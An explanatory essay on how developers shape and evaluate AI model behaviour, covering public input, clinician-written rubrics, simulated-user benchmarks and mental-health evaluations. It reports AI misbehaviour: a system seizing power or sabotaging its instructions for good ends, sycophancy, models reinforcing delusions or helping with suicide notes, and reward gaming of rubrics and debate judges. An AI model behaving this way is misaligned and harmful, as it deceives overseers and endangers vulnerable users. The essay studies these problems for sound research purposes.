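- A system that cares about outcomes for society might seize power to achieve them. Forethought therefore prefers narrow habits, such as flagging large risks, to broad goals, and would rank them below honesty and human control.
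- If someone catches a system interfering with its instructions, good intentions become a possible excuse. Forethought accepts that this is a real cost, which strict rules against deception and sabotage would reduce.
- Institutions can ask for what they want. A planning authority that cares about floods can require a flood check on every proposal, which is more predictable than relying on an assistant to think of it.

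Suppose the man with the meal-delivery business asks an assistant to design a label, and the recipe he pastes in contains peanuts that his draft doesn't mention. The assistant should point this out. This protects both him and his customers, so an assistant that cared only about its user would do the same, as it would in many of Forethought's examples. But an assistant that urged him to stop selling beef for the sake of the climate would be pressing a contested view on someone who had asked about labels.

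The dispute matters most where the user gains and others lose, as in the community of 1,000. Forethought's proposal would help little there, because it permits only a slight loss of helpfulness, and preventing the harm would mean withholding the answer. An assistant could make smaller contributions, such as linking to its sources, but even these require it to know what a community wants. Stack Overflow bans AI-generated posts, and an agent that reported every suspected fault to volunteer maintainers would add to their burden. No one has proven, either, that training can produce such selective judgement instead of a general eagerness to intervene.

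Forethought reads Anthropic's constitution for Claude as allowing a limited form of this behaviour, and OpenAI's Model Spec as forbidding the assistant to adopt benefit to society as a goal of its own. It also says that actual models seem more public-spirited than either document implies, though this is based on impression rather than measurement.

Its most useful suggestion is to ask people how they would want assistants to behave in everyone's conversations, not just their own. In the community of 1,000, each person would choose the private answer but would also vote for a rule that stopped everyone from using it, because the rule would leave each of them at 0 instead of −1. Ratings and return visits capture people's individual choices but not their support for such a rule.

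### Asking the public

Two developers have tried something closer to a vote. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers removed duplicates, kept the proposals that both main opinion groups supported, and reworded them as principles for training. About half of the ideas matched Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities.

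Anthropic trained one model on each version. The two were about equally capable and helpful, but the one trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test. The direct effect on products was small. In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

The requirement for agreement excluded the statements most relevant to the good-citizen dispute. One was that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and another was that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The two groups disagreed on both. Requiring consensus is a reasonable safeguard against imposing one side's values, but it leaves the developer to decide the questions on which people disagree.

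OpenAI's exercise, published in August 2025, started from an existing document, its Model Spec. More than 1,000 people in various countries ranked possible replies to sensitive prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with what the Model Spec implied. The two mostly matched. Where they differed, staff proposed amendments, then adopted some and postponed or rejected others. The public influenced the wording, but OpenAI made the final decision on every change.

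Both samples were small compared with the number of people these products affect, and the American one excluded everyone abroad. Kirk and colleagues point out that people may reach different conclusions when they deliberate together than when researchers question them individually. They call most participation of this kind "thin", because those who supply the judgements rarely share in the profits. Ranking replies can also miss shared losses, because a person comparing two good answers to a programming question can't see that nobody will now write a public answer to it.

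## Bringing behavioural expertise into development

A survey can show that the public wants an assistant to be honest and kind, but not how it should answer someone who hasn't slept for four days and is certain he is about to be rich. Deciding that takes behavioural expertise, meaning trained knowledge of how people think, feel and act. Different people have different parts of this expertise. Suppose the man with the meal-delivery plan writes to his assistant at four in the morning to say he has just ordered three vans.

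| Who | What they know | What they might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | How illness and distress show themselves, and what makes them worse | Sleeplessness and sudden spending can be signs of mania |
| Behavioural and social scientists | How people reach decisions, and how to run experiments on them | Having paid for the vans will make the plan harder to drop |
| Interaction researchers | How people respond to an interface | He accepts whatever the assistant offers at the end of a reply |
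| Model designers | How training and instructions turn into behaviour | An instruction to be encouraging is making the model skip the delivery costs |
| People from affected groups | What such an episode is like from the inside | Which words would have made them stop reading |

Designing a good response takes several kinds of expertise. A clinician can recognise possible mania, but a model designer is more likely to foresee that a rule telling the model to mention it will also produce worried replies to cheerful people who work night shifts.

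### Why social scientists

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, made an early case for bringing such people into AI development. They argued roughly as follows:

1. Human values are too complicated to write down as simple rules, so developers ask people many questions and train a model on the answers.
2. People sometimes give answers that are wrong even by their own standards.
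3. How often this happens, and which ways of asking reduce it, are facts about people that only experiments can settle.
4. Most AI safety researchers have a background in machine learning, which doesn't prepare them to design those experiments.

Irving and Askell gave several reasons for the second step. People have biases, run out of time and concentration, and may lack the knowledge a question requires, as when a layperson has to judge whether an injury resulted from medical malpractice. The right answer can also depend on the community, because returning an amount of money to a partner may seem fair in one place and mean in another. They wanted training to aim for something close to Manzini and colleagues' "ideal preferences", except that people would also be warned about their own biases.

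Irving and Askell looked most closely at debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. A judge can often follow an argument they couldn't have thought of, so debate might produce better answers than direct questions. But it might also train systems to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only with judges above some threshold of ability, and didn't know whether people are above it.

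"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) proposed testing AI debate with people as the debaters, because AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language. In one informal game, two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it to a judge who could check only a single pixel from each player. The honest player usually won. But a judge could have exposed the liar by demanding as many details as possible in fifteen seconds, which might not work on a fluent AI system. In a debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest debater never noticed. Letting a judge ask questions during the next debate fixed this.

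These trials were too informal to prove much about debate, but they do show the sort of flaw that people trained in experiments look for and that more computing power would not have revealed. Current models can argue fluently, so human debaters are no longer necessary, but the doubt about judges remains. Readers in Wen and colleagues' study accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, which is a good reason to take that doubt seriously. OpenAI was hiring full-time social scientists for this research when Irving and Askell announced the paper.

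### The proposal for "helpful friction"

Irving and Askell were concerned with people as judges of answers, whereas the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy on behaviour change, is more concerned with them as long-term users. Its *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) covers how behavioural science could improve AI systems' reasoning, encourage their adoption and help society adapt to them. The chapter on alignment, also published as *Align AI & Human Behaviour* (2025), criticises training on preferences.

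The paper argues that RLHF treats preferences as stable, consistent and formed before a person meets the AI. In fact, people's preferences shift with the options available, conflict with one another, and often differ from what people later do. Ratings also usually record a first reaction. An assistant trained on people's stated wish to save money might drift towards more lenient financial advice because users respond to it more warmly.

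The consultancy proposes several changes:

- Developers should train raters in the psychology of well-being and tell them to reward "helpful friction", such as a reply that gets users to re-examine an assumption.
- With data collected over months, developers could build a "digital twin", a personal reward model that gives someone's stated long-term goals more weight than the replies they liked at the time.
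- Some rules on psychological safety should hold whatever users' feedback says.
- Researchers should build tests for harms that develop over many exchanges, such as dependence.

A digital twin would require an intimate record of each user, including how long they paused over an answer, so it raises the same surveillance concern that Anderson and colleagues acknowledge in their own proposal. The instruction to raters is much easier to adopt, but it replaces raters' preferences with a theory of what is good for users, and that theory also needs testing.

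In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team ran an experiment in which 3,793 British and American participants faced four decisions designed to provoke well-known biases. In one, they had booked a hotel meeting room and then learned of a better room at the local library. People tend to stay with the hotel if they have already paid a lot for it, although they cannot recover the money either way. One group had no AI, and a second could consult a chatbot by clicking a button. A third had to consult the chatbot before answering, and a fourth had to consult a version that prompted them to reflect and never gave the answer.

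| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot, compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share staying with the hotel after paying a large fee | 29 points | 16 points |
| Extra share choosing a worse driving route after bad luck on the better one | 32 points | 10 points |

The reflective version, the closest thing in the experiment to helpful friction, did not clearly reduce either bias. When participants estimated a number after seeing a misleading one, their error was almost as large with the reflective version as with no AI, though the ordinary chatbot had the advantage of telling people the correct figure. In the other decision, about a magazine subscription, the ordinary chatbot steered people towards the more expensive options. Only 65% of the people assigned to the reflective version finished the experiment, compared with 70% for the compulsory ordinary chatbot and 94% with no AI. These dropouts make all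 the comparisons less reliable, because those who stayed may have been unusually patient.

Friction may work better for personal decisions than for short puzzles on a screen. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish schools provides some evidence for friction, since pupils who used it avoided the loss of learning that the standard chat caused. But a plausible idea from psychology can fail in a product, just as an engineer's idea can. The Behavioural Insights Team also sells this kind of advice, which is a reason for some caution about how much AI companies need it. However, the team did publish a result that partly undercuts its own recommendation.

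### Writing the behaviour specification

Behavioural expertise can first enter development through the behaviour specification, which developers use for both training and tests. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Dozens of people have written parts of it, and staff from many departments approve the final text. The post lists research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal, communications and global affairs. It doesn't mention clinicians or social scientists, but it doesn't claim the list is complete. Outside experts have had some influence; the American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles for users under 18, according to OpenAI.

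An expert who wants to change the model's behaviour has to consider a rule's rank as well as its wording. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation, whereas a default applies only until a user or developer asks for something else. In October 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Honesty and the avoidance of sycophancy are defaults. OpenAI wants the model to set aside the defaults on truthfulness only when a user explicitly asks, so that it doesn't drift from the facts to suit the mood of a conversation. The man with the meal-delivery plan should therefore get uncritical encouragement only if he asks for it.

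The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies less on ranked rules and more on explaining to the model why it should behave in a certain way. The two documents compare as follows on the subjects most relevant here.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Follow instructions in order of authority, with sensible defaults where nobody has given any | Attend to a person's deeper goals and well-being as well as the immediate request, without being paternalistic |
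| Flattery | Avoid sycophancy, as a default | Do not flatter |
| Reliance | Do not encourage isolation or emotional reliance, as a root-level rule | Accept the kinds of reliance that the person would endorse on reflection |
| Engagement | OpenAI commits itself to optimise replies for users' benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site" | Be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about someone is engaging |

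Both documents oppose flattery and pursuing engagement for its own sake. They differ more on who decides what is good. OpenAI doesn't let its models pursue society's benefit as a goal of their own because, if they chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone. Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement. Firm rules are easier for clinicians to write and for testers to check, but judgement works better in unforeseen cases.

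The companies also use the documents differently in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, but OpenAI considers people its main readers and uses a mixture of training methods to align models with it. Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude, trains Claude to understand it, and uses it to generate and grade training examples.

Behavioural experts can contribute to a specification, but this has limits. The phrase "non-beneficial time-on-site" leaves someone at OpenAI to decide which time is beneficial, and outsiders can't check a promise about the aims of training by reading the model's replies. The Model Spec describes behaviour that OpenAI expects its models to reach within about three months, and OpenAI acknowledges that they don't yet follow it fully. The document also covers only the model, so an expert worried about memory,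 or about who should have access to what, has to influence the product separately. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT to which the company automatically moves users it estimates to be under 18.

### Turning a rule into a rubric

"Avoid sycophancy" is too vague to score. A rubric breaks such an aim into criteria, each worth points, that a grader can check in a particular reply. Suppose a psychologist and a small-business adviser write a rubric for the man's original request, in which he pasted his plan and asked what was great about it.

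| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that each box costs more to deliver than customers will pay | +5 |
| Names a real strength of the plan, as he asked | +3 |
| Urges him to go ahead before he has fixed the costs | −4 |

A common way to compute the score is:

score = points received / total of the positive points available

One reply praises the branding, explains the delivery costs and then urges him to resign from his job on Monday. It meets both positive criteria and also triggers the fault, so it scores (5 + 3 − 4) / (5 + 3), which is 4 out of 8, or 0.5. Other replies compare with it like this:

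| Reply | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Costs and praise, with no urging | 5 + 3 | 1.0 |
| Costs only | 5 | 0.625 |
| Costs and praise, but urges him to resign | 5 + 3 − 4 | 0.5 |
| Praise only | 3 | 0.375 |
| Praise, and urges him to resign | 3 − 4 | −0.125, usually counted as 0 |

With these weights, a curt warning scores higher than a fuller reply that ends with reckless encouragement. If the penalty for that encouragement were 2 points instead of 4, the fuller reply would score 0.75 and rank higher. At 3 points, the two would tie. Usage data can't determine the right penalty, because it depends on how much damage such encouragement does, which the adviser and the psychologist know more about than the engineers do.

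Unlike a preference score, a rubric also keeps the reasons for a judgement separate, and it can give two bad replies zero.

### Using the rubric as a reward

To train on a rubric, a developer has a language model check each reply against the criteria and uses the score as the reward signal. The experts' judgement then affects many thousands of replies that they never read, and so do any mistakes in the rubric. A model could earn the five points by mentioning the delivery costs once, after eight paragraphs of praise. It could also learn to recite the costs to everyone with a business plan, including people who have already dealt with them.

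The experts therefore need to return during training, read the highest-scoring replies and rewrite the criteria that let bad ones through. It also helps to have different people write a second rubric that is never used in training, as Bai and colleagues held back half of their comparisons for checking.

### Designing simulated users

Conversations with people in crisis are private and rare, so developers often have a language model play the user. Whoever writes the instructions for that model has to make assumptions about how such people behave. If the simulated user describes his symptoms clearly and accepts good advice at once, almost any assistant will do well. But a real person in a manic state may be charming, funny and irritated by caution, and may never mention his sleep unless someone asks.

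Clinicians can correct the script, and people who have been through such episodes can judge whether the result is realistic. They could also play the user in a sample of conversations, so that testers can compare how the assistant behaves with them and with the scripted user. This is a variation on Irving and Askell's idea of putting people in a machine's place. OpenAI says it has developed evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Longer conversations matter because signs of risk can build up gradually, and OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT to give more weight to earlier parts of a conversation when judging a later message.

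### Choosing what an A/B test measures

Simulations can't show how real users will fare. In an A/B test, a behavioural scientist can choose which outcome to measure before anyone sees the results, such as whether people still think a week later that they made the right decision. The Behavioural Insights Team recommends that companies measure how users' confidence and decisions change over time, as well as how many tasks they complete.

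A scientist can also specify which users to examine separately. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At that rate, a test with 200,000 people per version would include about 300 such users in each group. Harm to so few people would barely change the group's average, so an analyst has to decide in advance to examine them separately.

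Seemingly minor choices about what to count can affect which behaviours a team keeps. In March 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…". The release note gives no figures and doesn't explain what prompted the change. De Freitas and colleagues had found that a similar hook made people send more messages without expecting to enjoy them more. A team that compared the two versions by message counts might well have kept the teasers.

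### Reviewing a release and reading incidents

Before a release, experts can examine how a model fails as well as how often. A 3% failure rate could consist entirely of clumsy phrasing or include advice to stop taking medication. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. This at least ensures that each new model is tested for them. If the results are bad, what happens next depends on who has the power to stop the release.

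Problems that get past a review may show up in use. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model within a week because automatic monitoring had detected more flagged content. Such monitoring works for content that a program can recognise, but a warm, articulate reply that strengthens a delusion may contain nothing to flag. Someone with clinical training may have to read the conversation to see what went wrong.

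Finding those conversations is difficult because they are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 100 in a million. Suppose a detector finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the other messages. The reviewers would receive about 1,090 messages, of which about 8% would be real cases. A stricter detector would send them fewer false alarms but miss more people in trouble. OpenAI describes the same trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease.

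### OpenAI's work with clinicians

OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of a programme that uses several of these points of entry. In August 2025 it said that more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries, including psychiatrists, paediatricians and general practitioners, had helped it build rubrics for long conversations, and that it was also asking interaction researchers to criticise its definitions of worrying behaviour and test its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September it set out plans for the next 120 days. These included sending some conversations that showed acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

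By late October OpenAI had a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries, and more than 170 of them had worked on its mental health research in recent months. According to OpenAI, they wrote ideal replies, devised ways to analyse the model's replies, rated replies from different models and gave general advice. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing good and bad replies in sensitive conversations. It asked outside experts to review the definitions in these guides, trained the model to follow them and measured the result.

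OpenAI claims that the updated GPT-5 gave 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August and 3 October versions in its baseline safety evaluations. The clinicians instead compared the new version with GPT-4o.

| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired replies in real use, against August's GPT-5 | Fall in undesired replies as rated by clinicians, against GPT-4o | Replies that passed an automatic test, August → October |
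|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians saw a clear improvement, but a smaller one than OpenAI's other measures suggest, even though a comparison with the older GPT-4o would normally be expected to show a larger gain. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the clinicians rated replies to especially difficult conversations. The figures for real use and the automatic tests measure how well replies comply with OpenAI's taxonomies, which the company also uses to teach the model. The clinicians used their own judgement, so their ratings are the better evidence of improvement, although OpenAI recruited them.

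A 39% fall also leaves 61% of undesired replies in place. The replies came from conversations that OpenAI chose because models handle them badly, so the share of bad replies in ordinary use will be much lower. Even so, OpenAI's estimates imply that, of every 100 million weekly users, about 70,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 150,000 have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI has since replaced both models and warns that changes in its methods may make later figures hard to compare with these.

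Other developers have drawn on such expertise. Anthropic has worked with ThroughLine, which runs a directory of crisis helplines, on how Claude should respond to people in distress. Gabriel, Manzini and their colleagues brought philosophy and social science to the study of assistants at Google DeepMind, and Zhang and colleagues at Meta built their survey on scales from the World Values Survey. Published research like this shows that a company employs people with the relevant knowledge, but a test that every new model must take is stronger evidence that those people affect its products.

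### Advice without authority

OpenAI describes its clinicians' tasks as writing, rating and advising. Its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose eight members it named in October 2025, is also advisory. When OpenAI announced the council, it said that it remained responsible for its own decisions. That is appropriate, but it also means that the company can reject its experts' advice. OpenAI launched HH, the flattering GPT-4o update, even though some of its own employees thought it felt wrong.

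Experts who only advise have the most influence when their work is built into the development process. A clinician who writes the criteria for a reward signal affects every later training step without having to persuade anyone at launch. But other people decide how much weight the signal gets, and the thumbs-up calculation showed that changing the weights can reverse which reply scores higher.

### When experts disagree

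OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, which the company calls fair reliability. How good that is depends on how often they would have agreed by luck. A standard correction is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If clinicians agree on 74% of replies and call half of all replies undesirable, chance agreement is 50% and κ is 0.48. If they call only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement rises to 68% and κ falls to 0.19. OpenAI reports falls in undesired replies without the underlying rates, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer.

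Clinicians are worth consulting even when they disagree, as they also do about patients, but their disagreement limits how much their judgements can guide training. If half want the assistant to give a helpline number at once and half want it to ask a question first, pooled scores will favour neither. Irving and Askell suggest that a system facing such a dispute should look for an action that is reasonable on every view, or hand the decision back to people. Here, a reply that asks one gentle question and gives the number might satisfy both groups. They also think that doing nothing is usually a safe fallback, but this is doubtful here because a person in crisis may take an evasive answer as a rejection.

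### Whose idea of healthy behaviour

Recruiting clinicians from 60 countries reduces but doesn't remove the risk that one culture's norms will be mistaken for medical fact. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to guide people towards friends, family or a mental health professional. That is sound advice for most people, but it could be dangerous for someone whose family would punish them for being ill or gay. Hearing the voice of a dead relative can be a symptom in one setting and an ordinary part of mourning in another.

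OpenAI gives one range of agreement for all of its clinicians and doesn't say whether those from different countries disagreed systematically. If they did, a single taxonomy would favour the views of its writers or of the majority. People from affected groups can help by identifying advice that sounds right to a professional but would fail in their own circumstances.

### Behavioural aims that collide

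Even experts who agree on every aim may find that training a model for one aim makes it worse at another. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, trained five models to write more warmly. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals' in areas such as factual questions and medical advice. They were also more likely to accept a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. They scored about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those would have missed these problems.

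A psychologist can reasonably ask for both warmth and accuracy, and a good doctor manages both. The models apparently learned more than a tone of voice from the warm examples. Clubic describes research in which flattery and giving in had separate internal representations, which gives some hope of teaching one without the other. In the meantime, a rubric can at least score warmth and accuracy in the same reply, so that kindness can't offset a comforting falsehood unless the rubric's weights allow it.

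Other conflicts are subtler. In OpenAI's example of how it wants ChatGPT to respond to a user who prefers talking to AI over talking to real people, the example reply encourages other relationships, then ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier. A therapist might ask the same question, because the answer could reveal what the person finds hard about other people. But the question also gives a lonely user a reason to keep chatting. An interaction researcher and a clinician could reasonably disagree about what numerical score it should receive under the rubric.

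## Measuring the behaviour of the whole system

Even if experts agreed on the score of every reply, those scores would describe only part of what users experience. Users reach the model through an app, with standing instructions, stored memories and a history of earlier conversations. A model whose individual replies score well can still behave badly toward a user over a month.

### What single replies leave out

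Some failures take several exchanges to develop. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes two from its own tests. One model suggested a balanced way to think through a job offer, but told the user to turn it down when pressed for a definite answer. Another asked a student for their own ideas, then supplied a thesis, an outline and a complete essay. A test of only the early replies would have missed both failures.

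Small risks also accumulate over a conversation. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of a serious fault, 18% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one, as would 63% of 100-reply conversations. Real replies aren't independent, since the model reads its earlier replies before writing the next one. One concession can therefore make another more likely. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had built a set of difficult long conversations to test for this, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them.

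Memory can carry the same effect from one conversation to the next. Suppose the assistant has stored a note that the man with the meal-delivery plan is a gifted founder who dislikes negativity. A tester who asks about delivery costs from a new account will get a franker answer than the man would. A simple check is to ask the assistant the same question with and without the note.

Outside testers usually reach a model through its developer interface (API), which lets a program send it text directly, while most people use an app. The app may add its own instructions, moderation, memory and helpline banners, so test results may differ from what most users experience.

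Even a change of instructions can alter the results. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 combinations of model, instructions and reasoning setting in simulated mental health conversations. In 61 matched pairs, instructions to behave therapeutically raised the score for handling risk in 24 and lowered it in 37. One small IBM model gained 18 points out of 100, and an Nvidia model lost 6. More reasoning before each reply lowered the score in 21 of 30 pairs. The average changes were close to zero, so neither change is bad in general. But a company that adds its own instructions to a tested model has a new system, and the old results may not apply to it.

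### Rare harm in an A/B test

An A/B test covers the whole product, because people use the real app, but it is poor at detecting rare harm. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 560,000 people in a service with 800 million weekly users. A new version that doubled the rate would affect another 560,000. But in a test with 5,000 users per version, the developer would expect three or four such people in one group and seven in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

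The number of users needed in each group follows from a standard formula, in which p₁ and p₂ are the two rates:

users per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two identical versions would appear to differ in one test out of twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five.

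| Change in the rate | Users needed per version | Expected cases, old version and new |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% to 0.14% (doubles) | about 33,600 | 24 and 47 |
| 0.07% to 0.105% (up by half) | about 112,000 | 78 and 118 |
| 0.07% to 0.084% (up by a fifth) | about 616,000 | 431 and 517 |

OpenAI could easily find 33,600 users. The bigger obstacle is counting the cases, which the calculation assumes someone does. Thumbs-up and return rates don't show how many there are. A man in a manic state may love the new version and open it ten times a day, which could raise both rates.

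Counting cases with an automatic detector takes a larger test, because false alarms make a real change harder to see. With a detector as accurate as the one in the earlier example, the test needs about 77,000 users per version to detect a doubling in cases. A rise in cases would also be ambiguous, because people may confide more in an assistant that responds more attentively.

Measuring how the assistant treats people in distress is more direct, but it requires an even larger test. Suppose a new version raises the share of these people who get a seriously bad reply from 10% to 20%. By the same formula, detecting this increase takes about 200 people in distress per version, and therefore about 280,000 users per version. The developer would also have to let the harm happen in order to measure it. If a program can play the distressed user, the same comparison takes a few hundred conversations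 and puts nobody at risk.

### How a simulated-user evaluation works

Alexander, Ward and colleagues (2025), at the mental health company Spring Health, built an early example called VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health). It tests how chatbots respond to suicide risk, and later evaluations follow much the same steps:

1. Researchers write personas. Each one fixes the user's circumstances, level of risk and willingness to talk about it. For the man who has ordered three vans, the persona would record four nights almost without sleep and his reluctance to mention them. K-Bench has 200 such cases, built by varying 122 features such as past trauma, sources of support and style of disclosure. In 40 of them the person is not at risk.
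2. A language model plays the persona and talks to the assistant, for up to 20 turns in K-Bench. ImpactBench also fixes a few "anchors", points that the user must raise at set turns, and leaves the simulator to improvise in between. Anchors reduced disagreement between repeated runs about whether the conversation had covered its objectives, from 18.9% to 6.1%.
3. Another language model, the judge, reads the whole transcript and applies a rubric that clinicians helped to write. For the man with the vans, it might check whether the assistant ever asked about sleep, and whether it treated the order as proof of his talent.
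4. Clinicians rate a sample of the transcripts, and the researchers compare their ratings with the judge's. For K-Bench, six clinicians rated 151 transcripts, with at least three ratings for each.
5. The researchers run the same personas against every model. Differences in the scores then come mainly from the models, whereas in real use each model meets different people.

### Transluce's evaluation

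The largest independent evaluation of this kind so far is by Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published results for 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The models held over 50,000 conversations, totalling more than a million messages, with 157 simulated users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Each variant averaged about 650 conversations, roughly four with each simulated user.

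Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts from organisations such as the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory ones that Transluce identified during the work.

GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69–82% of the simulated conversations. The newest models did so in about 2–36%, depending on the model. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they helped people reach human support more often than the older models did. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that the Chinese models did worse overall and rarely directed users to other people.

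These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because Transluce designed many of the simulated users as difficult edge cases. It also had to test the older models through the developer interface, because they are no longer available in their apps. GPT-4o may have behaved differently in ChatGPT, where most people used it. Even so, the drop is large, and Transluce gave every model the same kind of test.

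Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated someone's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when the details suggested that users were writing about themselves, and a few helped people write farewell notes to their families. Axios' *Study* (2026) quotes Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, as saying that models aren't great at detecting distress in such requests and "they'll still help with the task".

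Task completion can hide this kind of conflict. A rater who saw only the request and the finished letter would probably score the writing. Similarly, an assistant that drew up a good drivers' rota for the man with three vans would complete the task and overlook the four sleepless nights. Transluce didn't test whether training for helpfulness causes this pattern, but it would be a natural result.

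It is not obvious how to fix this, because novelists and people working through a bereavement also write about suicide, and an assistant that refused them all would fail many people to protect a few. Transluce therefore calls the creative writing a grey area. Asking who the piece is for before writing it would often let the assistant tell these cases apart, though the user would have to answer an extra question.

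Transluce also compared the apps with the developer interface, using special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It found that models were not generally safer in the app, apart from banners showing crisis resources. Results from researchers who can test only through the developer interface are therefore less likely to make the product look worse than it is. Users who assume that the app adds protection to every reply may be mistaken, though a banner may still matter a great deal to someone who needs a phone number, whatever the model writes.

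### MentalHealthBench

Most people who talk to a chatbot about their feelings are not in crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) argues that most existing evaluations focus on emergencies and use broad criteria set in advance, so it is unclear how models handle everyday stress, a difficult relationship or worry about a friend. OpenAI developed its open benchmark with more than 80 licensed mental health experts to cover this wider range.

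*OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, an article on the Spanish-language news site Diario TI, summarises the technical report. The benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations involving adults, teenagers, carers and clinicians. About 650 are not acute, 221 are highly serious and 344 are emergencies. Two experts independently wrote criteria for each conversation, and a third reviewed them. The criteria give each behaviour between −10 and 10 points according to its clinical importance, and they cover opposite faults, such as too little urgency and too little respect for the user's autonomy.

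OpenAI also consulted 44 adults from 16 countries who had used AI for emotional support, but only about non-acute conversations. It concluded that their views complement clinical guidance but can't replace it. That is sensible for emergencies, but in an ordinary conversation about a quarrel with a sister, the user may judge better than a clinician whether a reply was patronising.

OpenAI says that models have improved but still have trouble asking for the right context and judging how urgent a situation is. The trouble with asking for context also appeared in K-Bench, where models averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring risk, which means asking what is happening, how soon, and what might protect the person.

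MentalHealthBench appears to score replies to prepared conversations, so it doesn't test how a model's own earlier replies would have shaped the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of topics doesn't match real use of ChatGPT, so the average score doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT gets such conversations right.

### What the other benchmarks measure

The name of a benchmark often gives little idea of what a good score means. The main ones measure quite different things.

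| Benchmark | What the assistant faces | What the judge checks |
|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | Simulated conversations with people at different levels of suicide risk | Whether it recognises the risk and responds safely |
| K-Bench | 200 simulated people, up to 20 turns each | How it recognises and explores suicide risk, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, and how it behaves as a supporter |
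| MentalHealthBench | 1,215 synthetic conversations, from everyday stress to emergencies | Criteria written for each conversation |
| EUDAIMONIA | 969 opening messages, real or adapted from real ones, and 229 longer conversations | Whether it poses as human, cultivates attachment or prolongs use |
| ImpactBench | 4,854 scenarios with simulated teenagers and adults | 809 helpful or harmful behaviours, in areas from learning to privacy |

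VERA-MH and K-Bench start from a person in danger, while *EUDAIMONIA* starts from ordinary chat. It applies a design code that its researchers wrote after sessions with psychologists and trust-and-safety staff. The code treats some common chatbot behaviours as violations, such as giving unrequested compliments and using "we" to mean humanity. An informed adult can override these defaults, for instance by asking for role-play.

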